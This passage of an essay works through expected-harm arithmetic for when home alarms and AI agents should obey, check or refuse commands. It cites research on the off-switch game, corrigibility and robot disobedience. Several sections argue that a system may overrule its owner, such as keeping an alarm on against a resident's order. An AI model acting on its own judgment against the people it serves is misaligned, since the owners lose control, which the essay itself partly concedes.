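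That is probably near the top of the range. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 Dutch patients who collapsed in front of a witness with a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can end. When the first shock came within six minutes of the emergency call, 70% survived to leave hospital. When it took ten minutes or more, 33% did. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, each extra minute reduced the chance of survival by 6% of its value. Starting from 70%, that is about 4 percentage points, which would make d 7 instead of 17. But 84% of these patients received CPR before the ambulance arrived, which slows the decline, so someone lying untreated on a sofa probably loses more each minute.

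The daughter's command matters because treatment cannot start until somebody recognises the arrest. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of ways to speed up defibrillation, counts late recognition and late emergency calls as avoidable delays and notes that irreversible brain damage accelerates after about four minutes without CPR. In almost 199,000 witnessed arrests, patients who got CPR from a bystander within two minutes were 81% more likely to survive than those who got none, according to the American Heart Association's *CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024).

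The exact value of d hardly affects the answer. Even an instantaneous check would cause 45 of the 60 units of harm, because it would still refuse one good command in 20. A voice check that rejects a shouting owner almost a third of the time would be far worse. An R of 1,000 is too high, since a daughter whom the system refuses will pick up a phone. If a refusal delayed help for her father by two minutes instead of causing his death, R would be about 200, and the check would still cause about 24 units of harm while preventing 0.09.

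### Refusing without a check

The rule compares checking with immediate obedience. A system can also refuse a command outright, at an expected harm of pR:

| Response | Harm, ambulance command | Harm, toaster command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obey at once | 0.1 | 20 |
| Check first | 60 | 2.1 |
| Refuse without checking | 900 | 0.98 |

For the toaster command, refusing is better than checking. The check lets through one bad command in ten, and on these numbers that does more harm than leaving the siren on. Smoke alarms already work this way, since the hush button stops working once the smoke is thick enough. Checking would be the best choice if it caught more than about 96% of bad commands, or if refusals drove enough people to pull out the battery to raise R above about 2.3.

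Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* for software agents that act on stored facts, such as a customer's address. An agent can post routine documents to an old address without asking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. At still higher stakes, the best choice can be to decline without checking, because even a positive result from an imperfect check leaves too much risk. They also stress that a check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does. If the system would call the ambulance whatever the daughter answered, it should call without asking her first.

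### Putting the rule into software

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a filter that uses this kind of calculation to decide whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The designer sets a penalty for each kind of error, and these penalties determine the thresholds. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because someone who insists, such as a burglar, may talk the robot into it. An instruction from an unauthorised person counts as unsafe. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refuses below 40%, and asks in between.

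In tests on written instructions, the filter executed none of the 142 unsafe ones. Its full version needs eleven language model outputs for each decision, which could take up much of the time available in an emergency, though a variant needs only two. A home system would also need different penalties for different commands, since a single penalty for "refusing a clear instruction" cannot suit both a command about an ambulance and one about a siren.

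Telling a language model how bad a wrong action would be compared with asking a human, then letting it decide, works poorly, according to *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026). In the study, eight models faced decisions such as loan approvals and could either act on their own prediction or pass the case to a human. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, a model should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. When the models were given no such ratio, their actual thresholds ranged from about 53% to over 100%, and a model's size did not predict its threshold. Stating the ratio raised the share of correct choices by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, only from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised it to 79%, and after training on worked calculations the model's choices were almost perfect. Today's models are stronger, but a manufacturer who swaps one model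 for another could still unintentionally change how readily a house obeys its owner. Ordinary code can apply the formula the same way every time, even if a model supplies the estimate of p.

Sometimes the only doubt is whether the machine understood the command. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) calculates how many times a machine should ask for confirmation when it has to find out which of two things a person wants. If it mishears 10% of answers and each exchange reduces the value of the result by 1%, it should ask once. By the same formula, it should not ask at all if each exchange reduces the value by more than about 6%.

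### When raising the alarm is the dangerous command

The ambulance example suggests that systems should obey raising commands and check lowering ones, but this works only when a false alarm does little harm. "There's a fire, unlock the doors" and "there's a man with a gun" are both raising commands. Obeying the first can let in a burglar, and obeying the second can bring armed police to people who have done nothing, as happened at Kenwood High School.

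How much harm it takes to justify a check depends on how many of the commands are bad. With the other numbers from the ambulance example unchanged:

| Share of commands that are good | A check pays if H exceeds |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 670 |
| 50% | 74 |
| 10% | 8 |

This share can also change when people find out how the system works. Suppose that the fire command opens front doors in a city ten times a year for real fires and once for a burglar, so that p is 91%. If burglars then learn that nobody checks the command and try it 90 times a year, p falls to 10%. The manufacturer's records from before the discovery would still show a command that was nearly always genuine. People can discover such weaknesses without a manual, as activists did when they found that a traffic cone would stop a robotaxi. Designers should therefore estimate p on the assumption that every burglar knows how the command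 works.

The system should usually separate the report in a command from the request. If someone says "There's a fire, unlock the doors," it can act on the report at once by sounding the siren and calling the fire brigade, but ask for proof before unlocking the door from outside. It can also pass a report of a gunman to the police immediately, provided it tells them who made the report and that nobody has confirmed it.

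### Acting first and checking meanwhile

A system need not finish its check before it does anything. It can accept a command provisionally, act on it, and reverse the action if the check fails. Good commands then lose no time. A bad command that the check catches does some harm, h, before the reversal. If a mistaken reversal is no worse than a mistaken refusal, acting first is better than checking first when:

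p × d > (1 − p) × a × h

For the ambulance, the comparison is 15 against at most 0.09. The system should start the call and then ask whether the man is breathing. It should cancel the call only on clear evidence, such as the man sitting up and talking. If nobody answers, it should keep the call in place, because the daughter may be busy with chest compressions.

In the toaster case, acting first is better if h is below about 2.7, meaning a few seconds of quiet must raise the chance of a death by less than 1 in 370. Silencing only the siren could meet that limit if the alarm kept measuring smoke and notifying people. Burglar alarm panels already go quiet at the first digit while they wait for the rest of the code. Switching the whole alarm off would be much harder to justify.

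The system can accept a command provisionally only if it can undo the resulting action. An ambulance can turn round and a siren can start again, but relocking the door does not remove a burglar who is already inside, and a car cannot undo passing a school bus on a wrong "No". Where a command leaves room for choice, the system should pick the action that is easiest to reverse. For example, "Stop the car" can mean pulling over with the power on rather than shutting everything down in the lane.

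Authenticating in advance also saves time, because the owner does the slow part while calm. A phone that its owner unlocked a minute ago and that is in the same room as the alarm is decent evidence of who is speaking. But authentication helps only against impostors. An authenticated resident can still mistake a fire for burning toast, an error that a camera image of the toaster would catch and a code would not. The value of authentication therefore depends on which bad commands the system is likely to receive.

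A second witness can catch honest mistakes. The odds that the resident who blames the toaster is right are 49 to 1. If another person in the house would agree with the resident in 95% of false alarms but only 10% of real fires, their agreement multiplies the odds by 9.5, to about 465 to 1. Even then, a check is still worthwhile when a mistake could kill. The true gain would also be smaller, because people in one house tend to believe each other. A sensor in another room is more independent. No system should require a second witness before it raises an alarm, since many people live alone.

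Logging lets a manufacturer replace invented values of p, a and r with measured ones and find out whether burglars have discovered a gap, though it doesn't help the person in danger at the time. The log should not be open to everyone who shares the account, because an abusive partner could use it to see who had called for help.

### An order or a piece of evidence

The formula treats a command as evidence. The system estimates p, the chance that the person is right, and acts on that estimate. Many people would object that a command is an order, which the system should obey rather than weigh. The house belongs to the resident, and a system that judges the correction is deciding whether its own reading is wrong. Obedience is also predictable, which matters because a person with only seconds to act needs to know what a button will do.

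Some researchers have tried to make corrigibility, their term for accepting shutdown and correction, a fixed priority in AI systems. A system with this priority does not need to be persuaded that the human is right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a small set of fixed goals can guarantee corrigibility in a simplified game.

The best-known case for treating commands as evidence is *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which models a robot that wants what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to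 her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If he asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. If she refuses, she loses nothing, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. Rob defers to Alice because her answer gives him information he lacks.

A robot's uncertainty about what to do gives it a reason to obey people that does not depend on their authority. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain or the person giving the command makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch".

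Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalise this to any pattern of human error. Acting without asking is better when:

P(action good) × P(human wrongly stops it) × benefit > P(action bad) × P(human rightly stops it) × harm

This is the rule for checks, except that the human checks the machine and any harm from delay is ignored. Consulting her is worthwhile only if the bad actions she stops outweigh the good ones she blocks.

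Even a small error rate can make asking worse than booking outright. Neth makes Rob more confident, with values from −10 to 90, so booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If more than about 1.2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. One of Neth's examples of a misleading answer is a noisy channel that turns "yes" into "no", which is an ordinary problem for a smart speaker beside a siren. Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but he might not do what she said.

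Even a perfectly rational person can know less than the machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, the best joint plan can be for the machine to act without waiting for approval. A carbon monoxide alarm detects a gas the resident cannot smell, and a guide dog may notice a car its handler has not heard. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses the guide dog as a model for machines. The dog knows its standing purpose, works out what the handler is trying to do, notices when the command conflicts with the handler's safety, and then refuses or offers another way. But the dog usually refuses by standing still, which is much safer to do by mistake than most of what a car or a house can do.

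Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, found that a robot that weighs orders can do better than one that obeys blindly whenever the human is imperfect, provided that its model of what the human wants is complete. In their simulations, robots whose model left something out disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. An alarm system's model might leave out, for example, that a resident may silence a siren to hear the emergency operator. They suggest that a robot could test itself by obeying its first several orders and counting how many it would have refused. This test suits a coffee machine, which gets orders often, but a smoke alarm may get only one serious order in its lifetime. Their other advice, to err on the side of obedience for now, is easier to follow.

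### A panicked user who is wrong

Most of these models handle panic badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) mentions that people under time pressure may choose at random, but in its main model errors also become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. In an emergency that gap is very large and stress makes errors more likely, so a system built on either assumption would trust a frightened person too much.

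Suppose a man wakes at three in the morning to a smoke alarm that went off for no reason last week. He shouts that it is faulty again and tells the system to switch everything off, but this time there is a fire. If the system treats what he says as an order, it complies and he goes back to bed. If it treats it as evidence, it starts with a 98% probability that he is right, the same as for the toaster claim, and then takes into account that the smoke is getting thicker. If thickening smoke is 200 times as likely in a real fire as in a false alarm, that probability falls to about 20%, so the system keeps the alarm on and tells him why.

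Even a fixed legal limit on commands depends on evidence. Someone who prefers that the system follow orders could propose a law that forbids silencing an alarm in thick smoke but lets him command anything else. That law would also save him, but whoever set the limit would have to weigh how often people are wrong about smoke. They would do this before the emergency, in calmer conditions.

If he makes the opposite mistake and takes his wife's faint for a cardiac arrest, both positions lead to the same call. Even if panicked people were right about a cardiac arrest only one time in 50, calling at once would still be better than checking first.

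The view that a system should weigh the evidence before obeying has more trouble when a resident only appears to be wrong. He might see flames that the sensors have not yet detected and scream at the system to open a door it has locked against an intruder. If the system treats panic as a sign that he is wrong, it will be least likely to believe him when he most needs it to. It should assess what he reports and ignore how he sounds. Even then its estimate may be bad, and Neth points out that a machine free to overrule people is only as safe as the beliefs it starts with. A manufacturer ships the same beliefs to every home, so one flaw can cause the same failure for thousands of people, whereas panicked residents make their mistakes individually. The door therefore needs an inside handle that works whatever the system has concluded.
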